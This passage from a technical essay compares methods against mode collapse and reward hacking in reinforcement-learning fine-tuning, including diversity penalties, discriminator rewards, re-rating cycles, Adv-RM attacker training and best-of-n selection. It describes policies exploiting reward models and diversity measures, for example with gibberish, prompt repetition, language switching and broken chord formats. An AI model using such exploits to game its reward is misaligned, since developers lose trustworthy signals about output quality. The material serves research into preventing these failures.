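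A record of the policy's last thousand outputs would contain about 50 copies of that text. The drawback is that an output's reward changes as the record changes, so the policy may move from one repeated output to the next.

### A penalty for similarity within a batch

Suppose a batch holds $n$ outputs, and $s(y_i,y_j)$ measures how similar two of them are, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. A simple penalty subtracts each output's average similarity to the others, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$:

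$$\tilde r_i=r(x,y_i)-\frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(y_i,y_j).$$

In an example with four samples, three are copies of text A and one is text B. The reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.8. The two texts have a similarity of 0.1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Sample | Score | Average similarity to the other three | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy of A | 1.0 | (1 + 1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.7 | 0.65 |
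| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Without the penalty, GRPO would give each copy of A an advantage of 0.58 and B an advantage of −1.73. The penalty reverses the signs of all four advantages, so the update makes B more common. The penalty doesn't eliminate A, because B's penalty grows as B becomes more common. A and B have the same average adjusted reward when the policy writes A 72% of the time.

If all four samples are copies of A, each one loses 0.5 and every advantage is zero. The penalty can therefore hold off a collapse but can't reverse a complete one. A large enough error in the reward model also outweighs this penalty, as it does *ProteinZero*'s. If A were an adversarial output with a score of 4, each copy would still get 3.65, far more than B's 0.75. A much larger $\alpha$ would fix this case, but it would make diversity outweigh quality among ordinary outputs.

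### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues, who blame collapse on the extra updates that common outputs receive, divide each output's reward by the output's probability:

$$\tilde r(y)=\frac{r(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

Dividing each reward by the output's probability cancels the extra updates that common outputs receive. Sinha and colleagues prove that, if no reward is negative, the simple table policy ends up giving each output a probability proportional to its reward. If there are only two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, their probabilities settle at two-thirds and one-third. If two answers earn the same reward and one becomes more common, the next updates favour the other.

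In practice, an answer's probability is estimated as its share of the sampled group, and a floor on that estimate keeps very rare answers from getting enormous rewards. In the four-sample example, each copy of A would get 1.0/0.75, or 1.33, and B would get 0.8/0.25, or 3.2.

The test used puzzles with many valid answers. The table gives the share of those answers that the trained model's samples covered.

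| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Stacked blocks | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

FlowRL, a 2025 method meant to match the distribution of rewards, did worse than GRPO on the first two puzzles and only slightly better on the third.

These gains probably depend on tuning. Sinha and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of group size and floor on the cause-and-effect puzzles. Coverage ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, and the table shows the best result. With groups of four, the method barely beat the reported GRPO result. With the floor at 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 gave coverage of 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%. These results are too erratic to show the clear trade-off between accurate estimates and stable updates that Sinha and colleagues describe.

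The method was also used to train a small model that proposes drug molecules. The reward combined predicted binding to a viral protein with drug-likeness, a limit on hydrogen bond donors and whether software could find a way to make the molecule. With 10,000 reward evaluations, the method found 1,580 different molecules that scored above 0.85, while REINVENT, an established method, found 418. On a harder task with half as many evaluations and a threshold of 0.80, the method found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. Some of the gain may come from GRPO itself, because the comparison replaced REINVENT's whole training algorithm and didn't include plain GRPO.

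A program checked or calculated every reward in these experiments. The method would be hard to use with a learned reward model, because learned scores are often negative. If A and B both scored −1, the division would give A −1.33 and B −4, and training would make the rarer text even rarer. Adding a constant to every score would avoid that, but the choice of constant would affect the result. Scores of 1 and 2 lead to shares of 33% and 67%, but adding 10 to each score changes the shares to 48% and 52%.

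The method also needs a rule for when two outputs count as the same. In the puzzles, a program converted each response into a graph, a structure or a formula and compared those. Long free texts almost never match exactly, so under an exact-match rule every sample in a group would have the same estimated probability and the division would change nothing. Branwen's collapsed tunes had different titles, so a count of exact copies would have treated them as different tunes.

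### Equal probability for every good output

GX-Chen and colleagues, who argued that a weak KL penalty can itself specify a narrow optimum, keep the penalty and change the reward. They choose a threshold $\tau$ above which an output counts as good. Among the good outputs in a batch, they pick the one that the base model finds most likely and call it the anchor, $z$. The new reward is

$$\bar r(y)=\begin{cases} r(y) & \text{if } r(y)<\tau,\\[4pt] r(z)+\beta\log\dfrac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)} & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau.\end{cases}$$

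The optimum under the usual KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$. For a good output this becomes

$$\pi_0(y)\cdot e^{r(z)/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}=\pi_0(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta},$$

which is the same for every good output. Take two correct answers that both earn 1, one of them 15 times rarer than the other under the base model. With $\beta=0.1$, the new reward for the rarer answer is 1.27, just enough to make the two equally likely.

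The method uses each output's probability under the base model and does not measure how similar two outputs are. Developers who know the range of the rewards can fix the threshold in advance. Otherwise, they can set it at an upper percentile of each batch's scores, as GX-Chen and colleagues did for language tasks without checkable answers. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the method on language tasks with checkable answers and on molecule design. They report that it increased diversity in these tests without reducing quality and worked with the KL penalty in either direction.

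Ignoring score differences above the threshold helps against an adversarial output, because a 3-point lead there no longer increases its reward. But the new reward also removes the base model's protection against strange text. The best string that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340. If it cleared the threshold and the anchor had a log-probability of −100, then with $\beta=0.15$ the string would gain about 186 points, offsetting the extra KL penalty for writing it.

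The optimal policy gives every string above the threshold the same probability, so if 99 gibberish strings cleared the threshold for every good answer, it would write gibberish 99% of the time. A real training run may never sample such strings, but the method is still much safer when a program can verify that an output is good.

### A discriminator as a record of recent outputs

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a musician in real time. The model receives a melody and outputs each chord before receiving the next note. An earlier system, ReaLchords, used reinforcement learning to make the chords fit the melody and tended to repeat a few safe chords.

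The reward for fitting the melody came from eight small networks trained on songs to tell matching melodies and chords from mismatched ones. This learned reward used no human ratings. Fixed rules also penalised invalid output, long silences, stopping early and playing one chord more than four times in a row.

To this Wu and colleagues added a discriminator, as in a GAN. It reads a chord sequence and estimates the probability $D(y)$ that the sequence came from human-written songs rather than from the policy. The policy earns an extra reward of

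$$-\log\big(1-D(y)\big).$$

The discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest outputs, so its parameters reflect what the policy has recently been writing. If it were perfectly trained on equal numbers of human and policy sequences, $D$ would be $p/(p+\pi)$, where $p$ and $\pi$ are the sequence's frequencies in the human and policy data. The extra reward would then be $\log(1+p/\pi)$, which is zero for any sequence that people never write. A sequence that makes up one in a thousand of the human examples would receive about 0.002 if the policy wrote it half the time, 0.69 if the policy wrote it as often as people do, and 2.4 if the policy wrote it a tenth as often as people do.

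A discriminator that learns too quickly rejects everything, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues updated their discriminator once every five policy updates for the first 200 policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the policy's average realism reward over its last three updates exceeded 1.0. The discriminator received only 67 updates during 1,000 policy updates, so it was probably far from the ideal discriminator.

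The first test of the policies used recorded melodies, including a dataset left out of training. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct patterns in a set of outputs.

| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, unseen dataset | Diversity, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
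| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human-written chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity and slightly improved harmony. The difference in diversity was consistent across three random seeds. It was larger when a version of GRPO replaced PPO, with diversity at 16.9 without the discriminator and 26.6 with it. However, the Vendi score used embeddings from one of the reward networks, so it wasn't independent of training.

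Even without the discriminator, the policy's chords were about three-quarters as diverse as human-written chords on the test songs. The study is therefore about diversity loss and repetition within an accompaniment, and it doesn't show that a discriminator would prevent single-output collapse. Wu and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty is not enough in this setting, but their coefficient was only 0.001, so their result is weak evidence about stronger penalties.

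In another simulation, the partner was a model that improvised melodies and adapted to the chords. The discriminator raised diversity from 5.7 to 12.9 and harmony from 0.540 to 0.648. The supervised model scored higher on both measures, at 18.1 and 0.650. Wu and colleagues suggest that the partner had learned to accommodate the supervised model. With human partners, the supervised model's harmony was the lowest of the systems they compared.

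Twelve experienced musicians played with three unlabelled systems in varying order: the supervised model, ReaLchords and the new model. With each one, they played a set melody, improvised with a change of key halfway through, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. On average, they rated the new model highest for how quickly it adapted, how much control they felt they had, and how well the chords matched. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for the first two ratings but not the third. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

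These ratings can't isolate the effect of the discriminator, because the new model also had an entropy bonus and more training data than ReaLchords. The simulations are better evidence of that effect, since they included a version of the new model that lacked only the discriminator.

### Mode-conditioned training

*Forty Shades of Blue*, published in September 2026, tests a batch-based reward together with a learned preference model. During training, the policy answers each prompt six times, with a different instruction each time, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no other description. An eight-billion-parameter reward model scores quality, and an embedding model turns each answer into a vector $\mathbf e_i$ of length 1. The diversity score is half the cosine distance to the nearest other answer:

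$$d_i=\min_{j\ne i}\frac{1-\mathbf e_i^{\top}\mathbf e_j}{2}.$$

In the four-sample example, with cosine similarity as the measure, each copy of A scores 0 and B scores 0.45. Using the nearest answer instead of the average prevents a copy from earning credit just because another answer in the batch is unusual.

An answer gets its diversity score only if its quality passes a threshold, which depends on how five answers from the original model scored on the same prompt. The full reward is the quality score plus 100 times the diversity score, minus penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting. Once an answer passes the threshold, diversity can therefore count for much more than further gains in quality.

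When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, while the original model gave 18. On open-ended questions from real users, the average distance between answers to the same question rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, measured without roles, rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Most of this increase came from two multiple-choice tests, so the increase is weak evidence about the quality of the varied answers.

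A comparison of different versions shows what the threshold contributes.

| Version | Average distance between answers | Benchmark accuracy with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions without training | 0.145 | 56.6% |
| Quality reward only | 0.131 | 61.8% |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1, no threshold | 0.204 | 68.0% |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10, no threshold | 0.976 | 5.7% |
| Diversity reward only | 0.993 | 10.7% |
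| Full method, one role | 0.239 | 69.9% |
| Full method, six roles | 0.257 | 71.6% |

Without the threshold, a tenfold increase in the diversity weight destroyed the model's accuracy. The separate roles seem to matter much less, since a single role gave nearly the same diversity. Roles do let a developer turn the variety off by omitting them, but users who ask the same question without a role may still get much the same answer.

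The paper also compares its method with two from 2025 that reward both quality and diversity. DARLING multiplies the two scores, so an unusual but low-quality answer gets a low reward. An ordinary answer with a quality of 0.8 and a diversity of 0.2 gets 0.16, while gibberish with a quality of 0.1 and a diversity of 0.95 gets 0.095. Adding the scores would rank the gibberish higher, at 1.05 to 1.0. DivPO trains the policy directly on pairs of its own answers, preferring rare, high-scoring answers to common, low-scoring ones.

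On the open-ended questions, average distance reached 0.274 with DivPO and about 0.2 with DARLING, both methods from 2025. The new method scored higher, but its own developers ran the tests, and it didn't do better on every task. When the task was to propose a new research paper, it barely increased diversity. One version of DARLING increased diversity from 0.155 to 0.541, but its quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33.

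### How policies exploit diversity measures

The simplest exploit is to vary something that doesn't matter, such as the choice of synonyms. Embeddings are harder to exploit, but they seem to have missed a pattern in one example from *Forty Shades of Blue*. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. After training, the six roles named six different books, four of which had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). Part of the added variety may therefore come from a learned trick for choosing titles.

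Some policies also switched languages, and for one the problem was bad enough that the researchers increased the penalty at least a hundredfold. Developers have to notice each exploit of this kind and then write a separate rule for it.

A high diversity score can be a sign of poor quality. An average cosine distance near 1 means that answers to the same question are about as different as texts on unrelated subjects. The diversity-only policy reached 0.993 and could no longer answer most benchmark questions when given a role. When *Forty Shades of Blue* applied its full method to a model that reasons before answering, the distance on open-ended questions reached 0.909. Accuracy without roles rose slightly, but quality on a separate test of varied answers fell from 4.90 to 3.39, so the method's thresholds can also fail to protect quality.

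In the music study, Wu and colleagues found a different exploit when they removed the fixed rules but kept the discriminator. The policy learned to write sequences that broke the chord format and still earned high rewards. Restoring only the rule against invalid output fixed this. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and didn't increase diversity.

Even a perfect measure of diversity doesn't distinguish good outputs from adversarial ones. Suppose a batch contains four different adversarial outputs that each score 4 and have a similarity of 0.1 to one another. The batch penalty subtracts only 0.05 from each, leaving them at 3.95, far above an ordinary output that scores 1. The policy would then produce many kinds of nonsense instead of collapsing onto one. A quality threshold doesn't help if it uses the same reward model, because that model's scores for these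 outputs are already too high.

The type of reward therefore matters when judging the evidence for each method.

| Study | Basis of the diversity term | Reward for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Frequency of the answer in its group | Checked or calculated by a program |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Probability under the base model | Checkable for some tasks, not for others |
| Wu and colleagues | Discriminator trained on recent outputs | Learned from matching melodies and chords, plus rules |
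| *Forty Shades of Blue* | Other answers to the same prompt | Learned preference model |

The discriminator is the only one of these diversity terms that uses evidence of what good outputs look like. A tune of eighty identical notes would earn little from it, however highly the reward model scored the tune, because people don't write such tunes. The discriminator could therefore help against adversarial outputs as well as repetition. But developers need a large collection of good human examples to train it, and outputs unlike those examples lose reward even if they are better.

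## Re-rating collapsed outputs and changing the optimiser

A discriminator can keep learning from a policy's latest outputs without anyone rating them, because developers already know which texts people wrote and which the policy wrote. A reward model can learn from the latest outputs too, but someone has to rate them. When a policy collapses onto a single adversarial output, that output is easy to find, so developers can rate it and add it to the reward model's training data.

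### The repair cycle

The developer trains the policy until it collapses, asks people to compare the collapsed output with ordinary ones, adds their ratings to the data and retrains the reward model. The developer then trains a new policy from the base model. If it collapses onto a different output, the developer repeats the process.

It is important to compare the adversarial output with ordinary ones. If the adversarial output scores 4 and an ordinary one scores 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives only a 5% chance that a person will prefer the ordinary one. When a person does prefer it, the prediction is badly wrong, so the update is almost as large as a single comparison can produce. Comparing two copies of the adversarial output produces no update, because their features cancel, and most pairs drawn from a collapsed policy are like this. Branwen's rule of recording a tie when both tunes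 were broken had a similar weakness.

With a KL penalty, new ratings don't have to remove a degenerate family's entire reward lead. For the one with a 3-point lead and a base probability of $e^{-10}$, cutting the lead by a little more than half would be enough at $\beta=0.15$.

Re-rating addresses only the reward model's errors, so the cycle alone can at best produce a policy that still collapses, but onto a good output.

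Branwen's folk-tune project shows how slow the cycle can be. In the later rounds, he needed about a day of training to get one new counterexample, which he could then reject within seconds. Whether such a cycle ever finishes depends on how far each correction generalises. A few rounds may be enough if a low rating for repeated Cs also lowers the score of repeated Gs, but otherwise the cycle continues at about a day per round.

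He used the blacklist to try to get more out of each counterexample, but a snippet of repeated Cs doesn't match a run of repeated Gs, and the collapses continued. The counterexamples seemed to him to be growing more complex, though he didn't measure this. If so, the reward model had learned to reject the simplest ones.

The automatic failures may also have unbalanced his data, as he feared. They decided about 71% of the comparisons, so a reward model that detected broken tunes and picked at random in the other comparisons would still be right about 85% of the time.

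### Rating while the policy trains

Developers can also collect ratings throughout a run, before the policy has moved far from the outputs that the reward model knows. Ziegler and colleagues did this in 2019 and called it online data collection. They asked for ratings on a schedule. If a run was to use $N$ ratings, $N_0$ of them collected before it started, then after a fraction $f$ of the run the raters had to have supplied

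$$N_0+(N-N_0)\big[1-(1-f)^2\big].$$

Halfway through, this comes to 75% of the additional ratings. Training paused whenever the raters fell behind. Each retraining of the reward model started from the base model with a new final layer and made one pass through all the ratings so far, so older ratings still influenced it.

For comparison, the researchers also trained offline policies, using a reward model that had learned only from the base model's outputs. On summaries, with 60,000 ratings for each method, labelers preferred the online policy for 65% of news articles and 64% of Reddit posts. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its results table gives 64%.) The offline policy's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate. On the two style tasks, with 5,000 ratings each, the online policy won 50% of comparisons for positive sentiment and 52% for vivid description, so online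 collection made no real difference.

The gain on summaries is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because training runs varied a lot and the researchers could rarely repeat one with human raters. In the same set of evaluations, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 ratings lost to the one trained on 30,000 in 60% of comparisons, which is hard to explain except by noise. The researchers also evaluated the quality of summaries and weren't testing for collapse, so the results provide little evidence about whether interleaved rating prevents a policy from settling on one output.

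OpenAI found the method difficult to run. A bug in the data collection, the reward model or the policy training would break the whole system. Ratings had to come back within about 30 minutes, so by the time the researchers identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. Ziegler and colleagues partly blame this for their failure to notice that labelers were rewarding copied sentences, an error that fresh ratings could not correct because the labelers shared it.

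OpenAI concluded that working in batches would be better: collect ratings, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect ratings on the new policy's outputs. Branwen's rounds followed a similar pattern. But a policy can collapse while the reward model is frozen, and the next batch then consists mostly of near-copies of one output. Sampling from several checkpoints before the collapse would give raters more varied material.

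OpenAI also suggested asking people to describe or correct an output's faults, because comparing two summaries often means weighing different kinds of fault against each other. This could work well for collapsed outputs, since a rater who writes "it repeats one note" identifies the general fault, which the reward model would otherwise have to infer from comparisons.

### Training an attacker to find the failures

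*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that automates both the search for counterexamples and the rating. It trains a separate language model, the attacker, to write answers that one reward model overrates.

The attacker's reward uses two reward models, the target $r_1$ and a second one $r_2$:

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases} r_1-\lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1>T(x),\\ r_1-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

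The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the original model's answers to the prompt, and the constant $C$ makes any answer below the threshold earn less than any answer above it. Because the weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, once an answer has passed the threshold, the attacker gains far more by lowering the second model's score than by raising the target's. In a controlled test, the attack never succeeded without the threshold.

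Bukharin and colleagues kept only the answers on which the two reward models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired each one with an answer from the original model that the target reward model scored above average, and labelled the original model's answer as better. They then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

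They also attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. An attack counted as successful if the target ranked the attacker's answer above the alternative but a judge preferred the alternative.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success, Llama 3 405B as judge | A fault that scored well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
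| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

The human figures come from 50 answers per method. In the second row, they differ sharply from the Llama judge's, perhaps because the adversarial answers fooled the judge too. The faults differed between reward models, and attacks on one seldom worked on another.

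The controlled test, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, also compared Adv-RM with ordinary training. On every test prompt, Adv-RM produced answers that the target reward model scored above average and the gold model scored very low. A policy trained normally for three times as long as was best for it did so on only 1.3% of prompts. It mostly wrote good answers with small quirks such as too much formatting. With that reward model and that length of run, ordinary training rarely reached the severe adversarial outputs that Adv-RM found.

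The retrained reward models made training more stable. On real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model. In the controlled test, the highest gold reward rose only slightly, so most of the benefit was that quality held up for longer. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

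Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacker's answers were too similar, so that the reward model overfitted to them. If so, the problem resembles the one Branwen feared with his automatic failures. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can narrow onto a few outputs for the same reasons as any other policy.

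No person checks the added labels, so an unusual but good answer that the second reward model underrates could enter the data as a bad one. Like an ensemble, the method also misses any error that its reward models share. But it makes better use of disagreement than an ensemble that subtracts it from every score. In the controlled test, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 on the attacker's answers but only −0.05 on ordinary answers, where a penalty is therefore mostly noise.

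RRM, a simpler method, did fairly well in the same experiments, though training was less stable than with Adv-RM. It adds comparisons between an answer to the prompt and a random answer to some other prompt. This teaches the reward model to give lower scores to text that ignores the prompt, so it might help against a single output that scores well on every prompt, like the wedding stories. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test that. They note that developers could combine RRM with Adv-RM.

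*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Policies with three and eight billion parameters stayed closer to the original model when trained against the hardened reward models, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. Stronger adversarial training did not significantly increase that preference beyond what a medium amount achieved, and it made the reward model less accurate on ordinary comparisons than one trained without adversarial training. Neither project covers every kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues, who produced gibberish that scored higher than GPT-5's answers, leave training on such examples to future work.

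### Gradient ascent on many inputs

The remaining proposals replace the policy-gradient search. PPO and GRPO use only the reward model's score for each output. But the reward model is a neural network, so developers can also calculate how its score changes with each part of its input. Branwen suggested using this information directly.

A language model represents each token as a vector, and the reward model receives a list of these vectors, $v_1,\dots,v_T$. Gradient ascent moves each of them a small step in the direction that raises the score,

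$$v_t \leftarrow v_t+\eta\,\frac{\partial r}{\partial v_t},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and repeats this until the score stops rising. The reward model's own parameters stay fixed.

A developer could start from a hundred different tunes and improve them all in parallel. The tunes don't compete for probability as outputs of a single policy do, so each can reach a different local maximum of the reward. This search might expose many of the reward model's failures at once, giving more varied examples for retraining, whereas a day of PPO gave Branwen one counterexample. It could still find only a few failures if most starting points lead to the same maximum.

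The main difficulty is that the final vectors may not correspond to any text. The small GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, each a single point in a space of 768 dimensions, and gradient ascent can stop anywhere between them. Suppose the vector had only one dimension, $v$, with one token at 0, another at 1, and a score of $4v(1-v)$. Gradient ascent would find the peak at 0.5, where the score is 1, but rounding to either token would give a score of 0. A policy can only write tokens, so if a failure disappears on rounding, a developer who trains the reward model to reject it may be correcting an error that no run would ever exploit.

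A search over whole tokens, like the one by Kwa and colleagues, avoids this problem.

Branwen proposed his method but never tried it on the folk tunes. It is better suited to finding the reward model's errors than to replacing the policy. Writing tunes with it would require a separate optimisation for each one. Because the update does not favour text that the base model would write, a more efficient search would also reach adversarial outputs sooner.

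### Choosing the best of $n$

Best-of-$n$ selection keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs from the base model. It is the best tested of the three alternatives because the studies of overoptimisation and of ensembles used it extensively.

The choice can move the distribution of outputs only so far from the base model's. Rank all the base model's outputs to a prompt by score, and let $u$ be the fraction that an output beats. For a random output, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$. If there are no ties, the KL divergence is therefore

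$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Ties can only make the divergence smaller. For $n=64$, $\log 64$ is 4.16 and the fraction $(n-1)/n$ is 0.98, so the divergence is at most about 3.2 nats. For a thousand outputs, the limit is 5.9 nats. A developer would have to choose among roughly 200 billion outputs to reach 25 nats, the target Branwen set for his PPO runs.

This limit partly addresses both faults. It gives the selection fewer chances to find an extreme error, and it keeps much of the base model's variety. If the degenerate family from before, with a base probability of $e^{-10}$, has a 3-point lead and $\beta=0.15$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty almost always outputs a member of the family. Best-of-64 returns one about 0.3% of the time, however large the lead, because the family seldom appears among the 64 candidates.

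Best-of-64 sampling can still return more common faults. If the base model falls into a high-scoring loop once in 400 attempts, best-of-64 returns a loop about 15% of the time. It can also reduce variety when outputs are short. If the base model tells one joke 5% of the time, and that joke scores higher than all its others, best-of-64 would choose it for 96% of requests.

This protection requires the developer to generate and score 64 outputs for every answer a user receives. The method also can't produce outputs that the base model would be very unlikely to write, whether they are bad or excellent.

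Developers could avoid the running cost by training the model on its selected outputs, but the limit applies only to a single round. Suppose they repeat the selection with each newly trained model, and each model produces outputs in exactly the same proportions as its training data. The family's share would be 0.3% after one round, 17% after two and over 99.9% after three. Repeated selection can therefore end in the same collapse as reinforcement learning.

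### Putting the rating before the text

Branwen's other suggestion is to avoid reinforcement learning. The developer puts each output's rating in front of it and trains the language model to predict the combined text. To get a good tune, the user begins the prompt with a high rating.

If the model learns this perfectly, its distribution after a high rating is

$$P(y\mid\text{high})=\frac{P(y)\,P(\text{high}\mid y)}{P(\text{high})},$$

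where $P(y)$ is the output's frequency in the rated data. The model is trying to match a range of highly rated outputs, so the objective gives it no reason to prefer a single one. With human ratings it also needs no reward model, which removes that source of exploitable errors, though the raters' own mistakes remain.

A mistaken high rating can do only limited damage. If a tenth of the data has the high rating, $P(\text{high})$ is 0.1 and no output can become more than ten times as common as it was in the data. A worthless tune that was rare in the data therefore stays rare even if someone rated it highly by accident.

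The same limit restricts improvement. Branwen's data record only whether a tune won or lost a comparison, so exactly half of the tunes in any set of untied pairs are winners. Asking for a winner could therefore at most double the frequency of the best tunes. To get more from the method, he would have needed finer ratings or several rounds of generating and rating new tunes. Users can also ask for a higher rating than any in the data, but the model would then be extrapolating.

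This method could use his broken tunes, because the low rating in front of each one separates it from the good ones. Most of what the model learned to write would still be broken tunes.

Branwen didn't test this on music either. The nearest case is text-davinci-002, which gave repetitive answers, but the comparison is rough because OpenAI isn't known to have put ratings in front of its training texts. Training on prediction removes the incentive to collapse onto one output, but the model's outputs can still lack variety if the highly rated examples cover a narrow range.
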